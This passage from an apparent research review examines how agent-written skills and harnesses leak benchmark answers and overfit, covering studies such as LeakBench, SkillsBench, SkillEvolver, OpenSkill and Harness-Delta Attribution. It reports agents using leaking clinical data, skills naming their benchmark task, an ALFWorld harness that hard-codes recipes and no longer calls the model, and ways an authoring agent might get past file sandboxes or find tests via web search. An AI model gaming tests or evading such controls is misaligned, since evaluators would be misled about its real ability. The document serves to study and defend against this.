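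Evaluators can clear the memory after each test task, as Lee and colleagues do with their harnesses, or keep it and report the score as that of a system that learns during the test. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps the memory, and its 99% on the Game of 24 shows that GPT-4o can find a method and reuse it. That score isn't comparable with the score of a model that solves each puzzle without memory of earlier ones.

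### Clinical models built from data that does not exist yet

An agent that builds a prediction model can leak answers into it through its choice of data. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a model that predicts which patients will die in the hospital. The data included length of stay, the procedures each patient had, and complications that arose after admission. None of this is known when a patient is admitted, but all of it helps to predict death in old records. An agent that uses this data makes the same mistake as a human analyst who predicts high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs.

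In September 2026, Bao and colleagues ran agents based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra ten times each on simulated records. When told to maximize accuracy, with no mention of when the prediction would be made, both agents used data from after admission in all ten runs. When told to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither agent used that data in any run, though zero leaks in ten runs is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 30%. A chat session with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the later data under both sets of instructions.

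The first result is partly a fault of the instructions, because an agent that doesn't know the time of prediction has no stated rule to follow. A simple program with no language model, which adds whichever column most improves the score, also chose the later data. Agents broke an explicit rule only in tests from August 2026 with older models. DeepSeek V3 used the later data in nine of ten runs despite the rule, and GPT-4o did so in four of ten, but no full logs of those runs are available.

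As with other leaking columns, testing on new patients does not expose the problem. AUROC, the most common measure of accuracy (and the same AUC used for membership tests), barely reveals it either. In records of 430,731 real admissions, the later data raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, by 0.38. On the simulated records, one carelessly built model's AUPRC fell from 0.45 to 0.27 when the researchers retrained it without the later data. A hospital could expect an AUPRC closer to 0.27.

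An audit can catch this kind of leak if it checks when each piece of data became available. Bao and colleagues gave harmless names to the columns that became available later, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. A filter that looked for suspicious names caught the leak in all ten runs before the renaming and in none afterwards. A check that traced each column to its source still caught it in all ten. That check relies on agents to declare how they built new columns, so a false declaration would get past it.

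### How many answers fit in a short file

Even a short artifact can hold many answers, because answers take up very little space. Each yes/no label takes one bit, so 500 labels take 500 bits. By a common estimate, English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a skill of 12,000 characters, about four pages, carries roughly 12,000 bits, or 24 times what the labels need. An author that used a code instead of English could fit all 500 labels into 84 characters, because each character from an alphabet of 64 holds six bits.

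The bound for repeated test use, √( ln(2K/d) / (2n) ), shows what this means for a score on the n tasks from which an author wrote the skill. K is now the number of files the author could have produced, which for 12,000 bits is 2¹²⁰⁰⁰. For n = 500 and d = 0.05, the bound is

√( (12,000 × 0.693 + 3.7) / 1,000 ) ≈ 2.88

The bound on the gap between that score and true accuracy is therefore 288 percentage points, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100. Lowering the bound to five points would take about 1.7 million tasks. For OPRO's 57-character sentence about taking a deep breath, the bound is smaller but still about 29 points on 260 problems.

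A vacuous bound does not show that the author copied anything. It shows only that the length of the file does not rule copying out. The calculation treats all K files as equally likely, although an author is far more likely to write "check the column headings first" than a string of 500 labels. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, take this into account by weighting each prompt by its probability P under a language model. In the bound above, every file gets an equal share of the allowed risk d. In theirs, a likely prompt gets a larger share and therefore a tighter bound. With probability at least 1 − d,

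true error ≤ training error + √( (−ln P + ln(n/d) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

They applied this to prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short texts. On ImageNet, the upper bound on test error was 31.9%, and the measured test error was 25.6%. They also had a program build prompts of five tokens per class for images with partly random labels. As the share of random labels rose, training and test accuracy fell together, so the prompts had not memorized the random labels. But that program could only add words and check whether accuracy improved, whereas an agent that can read the labels can copy them into what it writes.

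The formula does penalize an agent for copying training answers into a skill. A language model that has never been exposed to a list of 500 random labels gives it a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A skill that contains the list makes no errors on its 500 training tasks, but the formula still allows an error rate of up to 60% on new ones. The skill would be wrong on half of the new tasks, so the bound is correct but uninformative. If the labels were in the model's pretraining data, however, the model could give the list a high probability, and the guarantee would no longer hold because it requires that P not depend on the training tasks.

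The weighted bound works best for short prompts and large training sets. With only 20 images per class, the bound for one set of CLIP prompts was 63.4%, while the measured error was 13.8%. Madras, Safyan and Zhang report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) that bounds of this kind are still vacuous below about 1,000 examples. To tighten the bounds, they gave the language model a description of the task before it rated the prompts. In a test on hate speech, with at most 160 training examples per prompt, the search selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?" The bound on its error was 46.8%, and its measured error was 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, made fewer errors on the training data but more on the test data (14.1%), and its bound was 163%.

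Skills are far longer than these prompts. With 500 tasks, keeping the weighted bound's allowance to 20 points limits the text to about 41 bits, or some 40 characters of ordinary English. Madras and colleagues also allow the starting text to come from part of the training data, which suggests that a skill's author could write a first version from half the tasks and revise it with the other half. Only the revisions would count towards the bound on that second half, but a few changed lines would still use up the 41 bits. Testing the finished skill on 500 independent tasks that were not used to write or choose it gives a much better guarantee, because K is then 1 and the bound is about six points however long the file is.

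## Separating the authoring agent from the test, from early 2026

An agent that writes skills from solved tasks has seen answers, so a fair test has to keep the answers to the test tasks away from it. In 2026, several research groups built controls that restrict what a skill may contain or what the agent writing it can see.

### What a skill may not contain

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, drew up content rules for a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents. SkillsBench first appeared in February 2026 and now has 87 tasks, such as repairing a failed software build or estimating flood risk. Each comes with a skill written by people, a reference solution and test code. Agents attempt every task with and without the skill:

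effect of the skill = pass rate with it − pass rate without it

If the skill contains the answer, this difference shows only that the agent can copy. A split offers no protection, because SkillsBench tests each skill on the task it came with. Li and colleagues therefore do not allow a skill to contain:

- file names, paths or identifiers from the task
- constants or other values from the task description
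- the exact commands that solve the task
- references to particular test cases
- expected outputs

In the spreadsheet task from the previous section, a skill could explain how to total one region's sales, but it could not mention sales_march.xlsx or 48,210. Contributors must also write their skills independently of the benchmark, from public sources or their own experience. The task instructions never name the skill, so the agent has to find it.

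SkillsBench uses an agent built on Claude Code to compare each submitted task's skill with its solution, and rejects the task if the skill breaks the rules. Other programs check that the reference solution passes the tests and that a person wrote the instructions. A maintainer then spends at least half an hour on each task that passes these checks. The current 87 tasks came from 400 submitted candidates.

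Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On one task the rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%, a result Perlich would distrust. Li and colleagues examined the skills for the ten tasks with the largest gains and found several recurring features, including file-format requirements relevant to the test code and task-specific descriptions. Neither feature necessarily breaks the rules, but both could help more on the benchmark than in real work. They concede that their controls cannot eliminate memorization.

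The average gain also can't be used as an estimate for skills in general, because the maintainers rejected tasks on which the skill made no measurable difference. This partly selected for tasks where skills help.

With three combinations of model and harness, skills that agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points compared with no skill. The agents wrote these skills without practicing on a similar task. Practice can help them write better skills, but it also gives them answers to copy.

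### SkillEvolver's training variants

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to give the authoring agent practice without exposing the test. Their system, SkillEvolver, is itself a skill that instructs an agent to write a skill for one SkillsBench task at a time. The agent works on a training variant of the task and never on the test task itself. A separate program generates the variant with different data and file names, and sometimes a different subject.

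The authoring agent first writes four different strategies and has a fresh agent try each one on the training variant. The authoring agent then compares the attempts that passed with those that failed and writes a skill from the differences. In a second round, four more agents attempt the training variant with this skill, and the authoring agent corrects the parts of the skill that misled them. Finally, five agents attempt the real test task with the finished skill.

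Because the data and file names differ, copied totals and hard-coded file names are useless on the test task.

Each SkillsBench task also comes with a human-written skill. An authoring agent that found this file could copy it, and the agent's score would then reflect a person's work. Zhang and colleagues delete the file from the training variant before the practice runs start.

A program also restricts the authoring agent to one working folder by checking each tool call before it runs and refusing any that reaches outside. The test task, its human-written skill and its test code are stored elsewhere. The program refuses paths that use ".." to leave the folder, and it follows symbolic links (files that point to another location) to check where they lead.

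Such a check could still miss a script that builds a forbidden path only while it runs. Keeping the test files off the machine until the skill is finished would be safer. Zhang and colleagues also don't describe any block on web access. SkillsBench is public, so an authoring agent with web search might find the original task online.

### The fresh-session auditor

Before SkillEvolver accepts a skill, another agent audits it in a new session. The auditor gets the skill, the training task with its data, and the records of the practice attempts, but not the authoring agent's reasoning or anything from the test. Without that reasoning, the auditor is more likely to notice when a skill relies on information only the authoring agent had.

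The auditor works through a list of checks. These are the main ones, with examples for the spreadsheet task:

| What the auditor looks for | Example it should reject |
|---|---|
| A name or description borrowed from the training task | A skill called "March revenue, northern region" |
| Any text of four or more characters that matches a training file name, field or value | "Amt_N" |
| Suspiciously exact rules of thumb | "Refunds are typically below 2.5%" |
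| A script that assumes a fixed layout | Adding up the third column without reading the headings |
| A script of more than 400 lines, which is probably a packaged solution | A program that fills in the entire workbook |
| A firm rule that no practice attempt supports | "Never use formulas" |
| A value that changes between tasks, with no instruction to work it out again | "The data ends at row 310" |
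| A main script that agents ignore while most of them fail | A correct totaling script that nobody runs |

If the auditor finds a critical violation, the author has to fix it in the next revision. The last check catches skills that look good but have no effect because agents never use them, a problem that has little to do with leakage.

The text-matching check reverses decontamination by searching the author's output for training items, which the auditor can do without seeing the test. Like other text searches, it can miss disguised copies, and it would flag a harmless mention of "Date" if the training workbook had a column with that name.

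Advice that suits the whole benchmark is harder to catch. For example, the instruction "Write a plain number in B2" contains no four-character match, and every practice attempt that passed may support it. The auditor also has no other benchmark to compare the advice with.

### When the author may read the answers

The training variant has its own oracle files, which SkillEvolver's authoring agent may read in stages. The agent starts with the practice attempts, which show what each agent did and whether it passed. If these leave the task unclear, it may read the test code. It may open the reference solution only if the task is still unclear.

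The staged rule gives the authoring agent less to copy, but the agent itself decides when something is unclear, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it opened the files.

They also adapted Anthropic's own tool for writing skills as a comparison. In the adapted tool, one agent reads all the training files, including the solution, from the start. Its skills scored only 33.9% on the test tasks, against 56.8% for SkillEvolver's, so full access to the training answers was evidently not enough to do well on the test. But the two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show what the staged rule contributed.

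The training answers can still reveal something about the test, because the program that generates the variants keeps the format of the test code and the shape of the expected output. An authoring agent that reads the training tests therefore learns how the real ones are likely to work, such as which cell they check and whether they accept a formula. This helps an agent that will produce the same report every month. It also means the score measures performance on a new version of a known task, which is easier than an unfamiliar task in the same field.

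### What SkillEvolver's score establishes

On 83 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 56.8% of its attempts with SkillEvolver's skills, 43.6% with the human-written ones and 29.9% with none. SkillEvolver's skills scored 48.2% after one round of writing, and the second round added 8.6 points.

This does not show that agents write better skills than people. The human authors were supposed to write independently of the benchmark, while SkillEvolver practiced on a close variant of each test task and could read its tests and solution. A fairer comparison would give a person the same variants, files and practice results.

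SkillEvolver did better than the human-written skills on 24 tasks, worse on 21 and equally well on 38. Much of its lead comes from 23 tasks that agents had never solved, with or without the human-written skill. It reached 40% on these. If that figure holds for all 23, they account for about 11 points of its 13-point lead.

Zhang and colleagues never ran SkillEvolver on another 20 tasks. The agent could already solve these, so they used its score without a skill. SkillEvolver's skills therefore could not make these easy tasks harder, but the researchers needed results from the test itself to identify them. The adapted Anthropic tool had no such exemption and scored 45% on tasks of this kind, which agents without a skill solved 94% of the time. If SkillEvolver's skills had done equally badly on them, its overall score would have been about 11 points lower, at roughly 46%, which is still slightly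 ahead of the human-written skills.

The overall figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by field. Weighting each field's score by its number of tasks gives about 64%. The breakdown covers only tasks with measured runs, so the overall figure must treat the others differently, perhaps by counting them as failures.

None of these results measures the effect of the controls, because every run used them. Zhang and colleagues compared one round of writing with two, but kept the same split, file limits and rule for oracle files. So their experiment can't show whether an unrestricted authoring agent would have copied test answers, or whether the auditor improved the skills.

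Removing one control at a time would answer these questions. If the test score rose when the authoring agent could read any file, the agent had probably found test material. If removing the auditor raised the score on the training variants but lowered it on the test tasks, the audit had been preventing overfitting. Researchers could also compare the number of finished skills that contain training values with and without the audit, which would require no additional test runs.

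The developers themselves may also have learned from the test. Zhang and colleagues report that they turned failures on SkillsBench tasks into new checks for the auditor. Some of these checks address differences between the training and test formats, which only the test could reveal. The authoring agent never saw the test tasks, but its instructions may reflect what the developers learned from those tasks. As with a reused test set, a new set of tasks would give a more reliable estimate.

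### A skill that named its benchmark task

One of SkillEvolver's successes shows what the controls can miss. The task was to plan household actions in a format readable by a particular program. The first skill explained the format correctly, but the agents meant to use it didn't load it. They wrote plans by hand in another format, and every attempt failed.

An agent decides whether to load a skill by reading the short description at its top. SkillEvolver rewrote this description to name the SkillsBench task and warn about the formatting error, and left the instructions unchanged. All five agents given the skill then loaded it and succeeded.

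The instructions may well be useful elsewhere, but the description was partly written for the benchmark. Someone who needs the same kind of plan at work would not mention the name of a SkillsBench task, so the agent might ignore the skill again. The auditor is supposed to reject descriptions that borrow from the training task, yet this one is in a skill that Zhang and colleagues present as a success. The split doesn't help either if the training variant and the test task share the name. Repeating the test with a neutral task name would show how much of the gain depended on the original name.

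### A rule that failed on a court form

In another case, the split exposed a mistake that the auditor had missed. The authoring agent practiced on a medical intake form, and the test used a form for small claims courts in California. Agents without a skill filled in the court form correctly in all four attempts, but agents with SkillEvolver's skill failed in all five of theirs.

Most of the skill's instructions were correct. The agents still passed 43 of the 47 individual checks, including those for page order and checkbox encoding. All four failures occurred because the authoring agent had learned to fill in only the fields mentioned in the case description and leave the rest blank. That works for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that must be marked "no" when the description doesn't mention the subject.

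A text search cannot find this mistake, because the rule contains no file name, number or copied answer. The practice attempts also gave good evidence for the rule. The second round made the mistake worse, because the authoring agent practiced on the same medical form again and stated the rule more firmly.

The test exposed the rule only because the variant used a different type of form. The rule would probably have passed on another medical form with new patients and file names. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of form, which could show the authoring agent that the rule has exceptions. How different a variant is therefore matters as much as whether it reuses any data, and SkillEvolver's variants only sometimes change the subject.

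### SkillRevise: revising a skill on the task that scores it

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) reports its main results without a split. An agent writes a skill for a task, another run attempts the task with it, and the real test code checks the outcome. If the attempt fails, the system diagnoses the failure and revises the skill, up to three times. It stops as soon as an attempt passes and keeps the version with the best result.

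With GPT-5.5, this raised the number of solved SkillsBench tasks from 31 of 86 to 53, or from 36.05% to 61.63%. The higher figure fairly describes how often the system can solve a task when it gets feedback from the tests. It doesn't measure how well the skills would work on new tasks, because the same tests were used to guide the revisions, choose the winner and compute the score.

Extra attempts alone could explain part of the gain. The agent without a skill had one attempt per task, while SkillRevise had up to four. An agent with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁴). The paper also compares SkillRevise with a simpler procedure that rewrites the skill three times and solves 33 tasks, but that procedure is scored after its third rewrite, while SkillRevise is scored on its best attempt.

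Giving the finished skills to other models removes this advantage, because the skills no longer change. On 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, its skills raised the number solved by Claude Opus 4.7 from 16 to 33, and by Kimi K2.6 from 16 to 19. The skills therefore contained something other models could use, but this could have been either a good procedure or a copied answer, since both would work on the same task.

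The paper relies on a manual audit to rule out copied answers. The system may use file names, values and test feedback while it repairs a skill, but the final version must not contain them. The reviewers looked for five kinds of leak:

- answers or solution steps
- names and values from one task
- guesses about hidden tests
- repairs that fit only one case
- task facts in the system's memory of general repair rules

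They found no direct answer leaks.

The reviewers read only a sample of the skills. If they had read 30 and found no leaks, the true rate of leaks could still be about 10%. The paper calls the audit a "qualitative safeguard" and acknowledges that test feedback can encourage overfitting. Its logs give some reason for concern, because the system diagnosed hard-coded or overly specific repairs as the main problem in two of 122 revisions and as a secondary problem in ten. These labels cover all attempted versions, so the final skills may have fewer of these problems.

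### OpenSkill: tests that the author writes

Hiding the real tests from the authoring agent avoids overfitting to them. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the real task and its files, but not the test code or the solution. The agent researches the subject on the web, writes a skill and improves it using tests that the system creates itself.

A separate session writes these tests. It can see the files the author produced, but not the author's reasoning or code, so it is less likely to repeat the author's mistakes. It looks for facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a result it can recompute from the input. If a test fails, the author revises the skill, up to three times.

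With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenSkill's skills reached 43.6% on SkillsBench, compared with 44.5% for human-written skills and 25.5% without skills. These figures are not directly comparable with SkillEvolver's. The same model scored 29.9% without a skill in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the test setup alone makes a noticeable difference.

The self-written tests were a poor guide to the real ones. Yan and colleagues compared the two on 84 tasks:

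| | Passed the real tests | Failed the real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the self-written tests | 39.3% | 29.8% |
| Failed the self-written tests | 9.5% | 21.4% |

The self-written tests and the real ones agreed on 60.7% of the tasks. Unrelated tests with the same pass rates would agree about 49.6% of the time, so kappa is only 0.22. A skill that passed the self-written tests had a 57% chance of passing the real ones, compared with 49% for all skills.

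This is compatible with another result, in which the self-written tests covered 88.9% of the purposes of the real tests on 15 tasks, because a test can have the right purpose and still be too lenient. For example, both suites might check that a file contains revenue figures, while only the real one checks that the figures are correct. Of the 25 tasks that passed only the self-written tests, 12 were near misses that failed a few of the real checks.

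Weak agreement with the real tests makes these tests less useful for improving a skill. It is also some evidence that their author hadn't seen the real tests, because an author who had seen them could have written tests that agreed almost perfectly.

The isolation depends partly on trusting the agent not to look for the real tests. Yan and colleagues run the test writer in a separate session and don't tell it where the real tests are, but without a file sandbox, the agent could find them if they were in the same container. The system also removes the benchmark's name from every web search. This makes the agent less likely to find the benchmark's own pages, but a distinctive task description could still lead it there. Han and colleagues studied search agents that did find copies of other tests.

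In OpenSkill, the authoring agent works on the real input, so it could solve the task and put the result into the skill without ever seeing an official answer. SkillEvolver prevents this. Even if the authoring agent doesn't do this, part of the gain over an agent without a skill may come from more work on the same problem, since writing a skill took about 749,000 tokens per task, roughly nine times as many as a single test attempt. Testing the skill on a variant of the task with new data would show whether it contains a reusable method or a finished solution.

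### EngramBench: frozen skills and unrelated projects

A stricter test gives the using agent a different project. *EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 30 learning tasks and 13 test tasks in which agents develop business software over several hours. The two groups share engineering problems but no code or business logic. For example, an agent might learn to prevent duplicate transactions in a billing system, then need the same idea in a program for booking capacity.

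Tan and colleagues trace each test task to events in the learning records that could have taught the necessary method. These records include mistakes, repairs and the results of hidden tests. Without this tracing, a failure would be hard to interpret, because the authoring agent might have written poor skills or might never have encountered the problem.

When the skills are finished, Tan and colleagues freeze them and compute a hash of the files. The agent that uses the skills works in a new environment without the learning projects, and it can't revise the skills during the test. After it submits its software, another container runs the hidden checks.

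The hash proves that the skills did not change after the freeze, but not that their author knew nothing about the test beforehand or that nobody tried several sets and froze the best. Tan and colleagues report that they chose the main set for its coverage of engineering methods, not for its test score. They designed one of the comparison sets after seeing earlier results, and label that comparison exploratory.

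They have tested four of the 13 projects, with three runs per project for each set of skills:

| Skills | Hidden checks passed | Average coding time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.63% | 189 minutes |
| 20 skills from the full learning records | 51.25% | 84 minutes |
| 20 skills from records with 70% of the text removed | 52.60% | 92 minutes |
| Three basic skills from the full set | 48.36% | at least 191 minutes |

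The evidence for better software is weak. The percentages amount to 24 more passed checks out of 519 with the full set, 20 of them from one project. On another project, the agent did slightly worse. The time saving is much larger, though 12 runs per set is a small sample.

Tan and colleagues conclude from the third row that the quality of the lessons matters more than the amount of experience. The difference between 51.25% and 52.60% is only seven checks, so it could equally be due to chance. The result does suggest that the authoring agent could do without most of the text.

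The projects are unrelated as businesses, but they use the same programming languages, starting structure and types of hidden check. The skills could therefore still contain habits that suit EngramBench in particular, and a split within one benchmark does not remove such shortcuts.

Unrelated tasks are hard to identify in some subjects. In the Kaggle contests that Jin and colleagues studied, for example, later entries can reuse earlier winning code.

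### Held-out skills in a search index

Agents with access to thousands of skills need a search program to find the right one, and that program needs an uncontaminated test too. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained such programs on a collection of 34,396 skills. They had few real examples of which skill helps with which task, so they used language models to write thousands more.

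A skill can enter this training data as the correct result for a task, as a wrong result that the program learns to rank lower, or as the seed from which a language model writes a new task. Removing a test skill only from the correct results would still allow it in the other two roles. If it remained as a wrong result, the program would learn to rank it lower, which could make the test score too low instead of too high.

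Murtaza and colleagues report that none of the 4,486 skills used as correct results in one synthetic training set are correct results in their real test. They also rejected any generated task whose first 200 characters had a Jaccard similarity of 0.70 or more with a real task. Their second training set includes about 20 rewordings of each real task, which all have to stay on the same side of the split as the original.

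They then tested the search programs on synthetic tasks with held-out skills and on real tasks from SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench. The table gives the average share of the correct skills that appeared among the first ten results.

| Search program | 2,414 synthetic tasks | 21 SkillsBench tasks | 10 Terminal-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 54.9% | 85.0% |
| After aggressive training | 57.7% | 50.7% | 65.0% |
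| After training that limits changes to the model | 60.8% | 54.0% | 85.0% |

Aggressive training raised the score on held-out synthetic tasks but lowered it on real ones. The program would have seemed better to anyone who looked only at the large synthetic test. The two real tests are too small for precise estimates, but scores fell on both. Holding out the skills did not make the synthetic test representative of real work, because its tasks had the same artificial origin as the training tasks.

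### Old controls and new ones

Most controls on authoring agents adapt methods evaluators already used for training data or for agents taking a test. The newer controls deal with an author that can read the training answers, choose which to use, and write instructions for another agent.

| Control on the authoring agent | Earlier counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Training variants with new data and file names | Train/test splits; rewritten test questions | The author practices on the variant, and the original task becomes the test |
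| Search of the skill for training names and values | N-gram searches of training data for test items | The search looks for training content in the author's output |
| File limits for the author | Isolated environments for agents taking a test | The limits apply before the test, while the author writes |
| Benchmark names removed from web searches | Search filters during a test | The filter applies to the author's research |
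| Frozen skills with a hash | Hashes of private test items | The hash covers the skills instead of the test |
| Sources that the test could not have influenced | Splits by date | Evaluators trace borrowing between tasks |
| Deletion of the human-written skill | Removal of solutions from test environments | The deleted file is a guide that the author might copy |
| Fresh-session audit of each skill | Language models that review test transcripts | The audit can send a skill back before anyone uses it |
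| Staged access to training answers | None among the earlier controls | The author must try to learn from practice first |
| Tests written without the real test code | None among the earlier controls | The author gets feedback while the real tests stay hidden |

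## What held-out tests showed about agent-written artifacts, from mid-2026

A skill or harness that contains no copied answers can still be useless on new tasks, so it also needs a held-out test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) pointed out that several studies had revised a harness using a benchmark's own tests and then reported its score on the same benchmark. Lee and colleagues had done this with their TerminalBench-2 harness.

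Those studies also did not compare their results with an agent that kept its original harness and had the same number of attempts. A search that tries five versions of a harness attempts every task five times, and an agent with its original harness would also solve more tasks in five attempts.

### Revised harnesses and repeated attempts

Wang and colleagues made that comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the 89 command-line tasks with 28 repaired. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and started each with a harness that offered only a shell. They revised the harness with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which an agent reads the records of earlier attempts and changes the prompts, tools, skills and memory. They switched off the part of AHE that looks for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark.

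Every method could use up to five attempts per task. In repeated sampling, the attempts are independent, while in sequential refinement the agent starts each new attempt with a summary of the previous one. The table gives average success for the three models. Where test results were available, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
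|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One revised harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separately revised harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When test results had guided the revisions, the best shared harness solved 69.7% of the tasks in a single attempt, 2.1 points more than the original. Wang and colleagues compare this with 82.0% for repeated sampling, which is unfair because repeated sampling uses the tests to choose the best of five samples. A fairer figure to compare with the 82.0% is 79.0%, still three points lower.

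Repeated sampling requires the agent to make five attempts at every future task and, if there are no tests, to recognize the best one. The table does not include this extra work. A good harness would keep helping with one attempt per task, but only if it works on tasks that its author has not seen.

### A split of Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues divided the 89 tasks into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for the test. AHE revised the harness on the training tasks, and the validation tasks were used to choose which version to keep. On the test tasks, the three models averaged 63.2% with both the original and the revised harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two attempts at each of 34 tasks, one success adds about 1.5 points, so the gain and the loss each amount to about one success.

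Wang and colleagues conclude that the revisions contain task-specific shortcuts and that the method is prone to severe overfitting. Their results support a weaker conclusion, partly because the revisions added only 2.1 points even when the harness was revised and scored on the same tasks, which left little gain to lose on held-out tasks. The test also had only 34 tasks. At 63% accuracy, a model's score on that many tasks has a standard error of 6 to 8 points, depending on how often the two attempts at a task agree. Running both harnesses on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but it could still have missed a gain of a few points.

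Another of their explanations is that a better harness can do little to raise scores on Terminal-Bench. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning.

### Games that the agent learns while playing

Revision helped much more in games with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games without instructions, scored by how efficiently the agent completes the levels compared with people. On its 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. When they could revise only their memory, the two models scored 59.3 and 25.9, so revising skills and tools as well added 18.2 and 12.3 points. The gains were smaller on five longer games from EdgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.8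 went from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

The agent revised its harness separately for each game, and its score was the best it reached in that game, so these are not held-out results. They are good evidence that an agent can learn a game by writing tools for it, but Wang and colleagues did not test the finished harnesses on other games.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

A score on new tasks shows whether a gain carries over, but not where it came from. In October 2026, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, proposed a way to break it down. Let H₀ be the original harness, H₁ the revised one, and S(H) the score of a harness on the search set. They build two more harnesses for comparison:

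- H₀ᶜ is the original harness with as much computation per task as the revised one uses. If H₁ calls the model ten times, H₀ might run ten times and take a majority vote.
- H₁ⁿ is a copy of the revised harness in which an auditor has disabled every shortcut it detected.

The gain then splits into

extra compute: T = S(H₀ᶜ) − S(H₀)

overfitting: O = S(H₁) − S(H₁ⁿ)

remainder: G = S(H₁ⁿ) − S(H₀ᶜ)

and the three parts add up to S(H₁) − S(H₀).

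In one run by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 13 more of 48 SWE-bench Verified tasks with its revised harness than with the original. The revised harness warned the agent whenever its fix added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more, because successful fixes in the search set tended to be short. With the warning disabled, the model solved three fewer tasks. The revised harness also called the model 1.44 times as often. With three tries per task instead of two, the model solved three more tasks using the original harness. Subtracting both effects leaves seven tasks, or 54% of the gain, for other changes, such as a message that tells the agent when an edit has had no effect.

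Ding and colleagues examined 25 combinations of model, benchmark and revision method, with 11 models in all. Of these, 21 had a statistically significant gain on the search set. Overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. Together they made up more than half of it in 14 of the 21 cases. The averages for each benchmark are very different:

| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
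|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one question) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supplied 13 of the 21 cases, so the 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. If all four benchmarks counted equally, overfitting would account for 44% and extra compute for 22%. The large share of extra compute on CREATE makes sense because the test rewards a long list of different good answers. One revised harness called the model 20 times per question to collect more such answers.

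### A harness that stopped calling the model

In ALFWorld, the agent reads a description of a room and types commands to complete a chore, such as heating a potato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a harness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which at first completed none of the 50 games used in the search. During the search, the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and the success rate on those games reached 100%. By then the harness no longer called the small model. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, a fixed recipe for each kind of chore, and rules for choosing the next command.

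This program also completed 93.3% of 120 held-out games. Some involved types of chore absent from the search set, such as cooling an object, yet the code already had a recipe for cooling. Ding and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.8 had learned about the benchmark in training. If so, the contamination passed from the authoring agent's weights into the harness, which neither splitting the games nor searching the small model's training data could prevent.

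The program is an excellent, inexpensive way to play ALFWorld, but its score is meaningless as a measurement of an agent built on the small model.

### Why the overfitting share is a lower bound

An agent carries out the audit, following written instructions. It searches the harness and its logs for lookup tables, constant answers, string matching and thresholds fitted to the benchmark, then disables each shortcut it finds with the smallest change it can make. It may miss a shortcut, and it has to leave one in place if removing it would break something unrelated. G still includes the effect of any remaining shortcut, so G is an upper bound on real improvement and O is a lower bound on overfitting.

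The remaining gain also includes luck, because the revised harness is whichever version scored highest on the search set, while the significance test assumes it was chosen in advance. On SWE-bench Verified, one model solved four more of the 48 search tasks with its revised harness than with the original, and another solved six more. The audit found no overfitting or use of extra compute in either revised harness. On 50 held-out tasks, both models did worse with the revised harnesses than with the original.

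A person reviews the audit twice, when the agent proposes how to match the compute and when it proposes which shortcuts to disable. Both decisions depend on what the harness is for. Ten attempts combined by majority vote make a much weaker baseline than ten attempts where a single success is enough. Shortcuts can also be hard to tell from useful knowledge. In a skill written for ALFWorld, the audit counted the instruction to heat things in the microwave as overfitting, although every player needs to know it. Disabling useful knowledge makes O too large, so the lower bound holds only if the reviewer catches such mistakes.

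Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the search set in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in eight. Ding and colleagues tried the usual remedy, choosing the version with the best validation score instead of the best search score. This improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and worsened it in six. It helped most on SWE-bench Verified, by an average of 8.5 points.

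### Shortcuts that also work on held-out tasks

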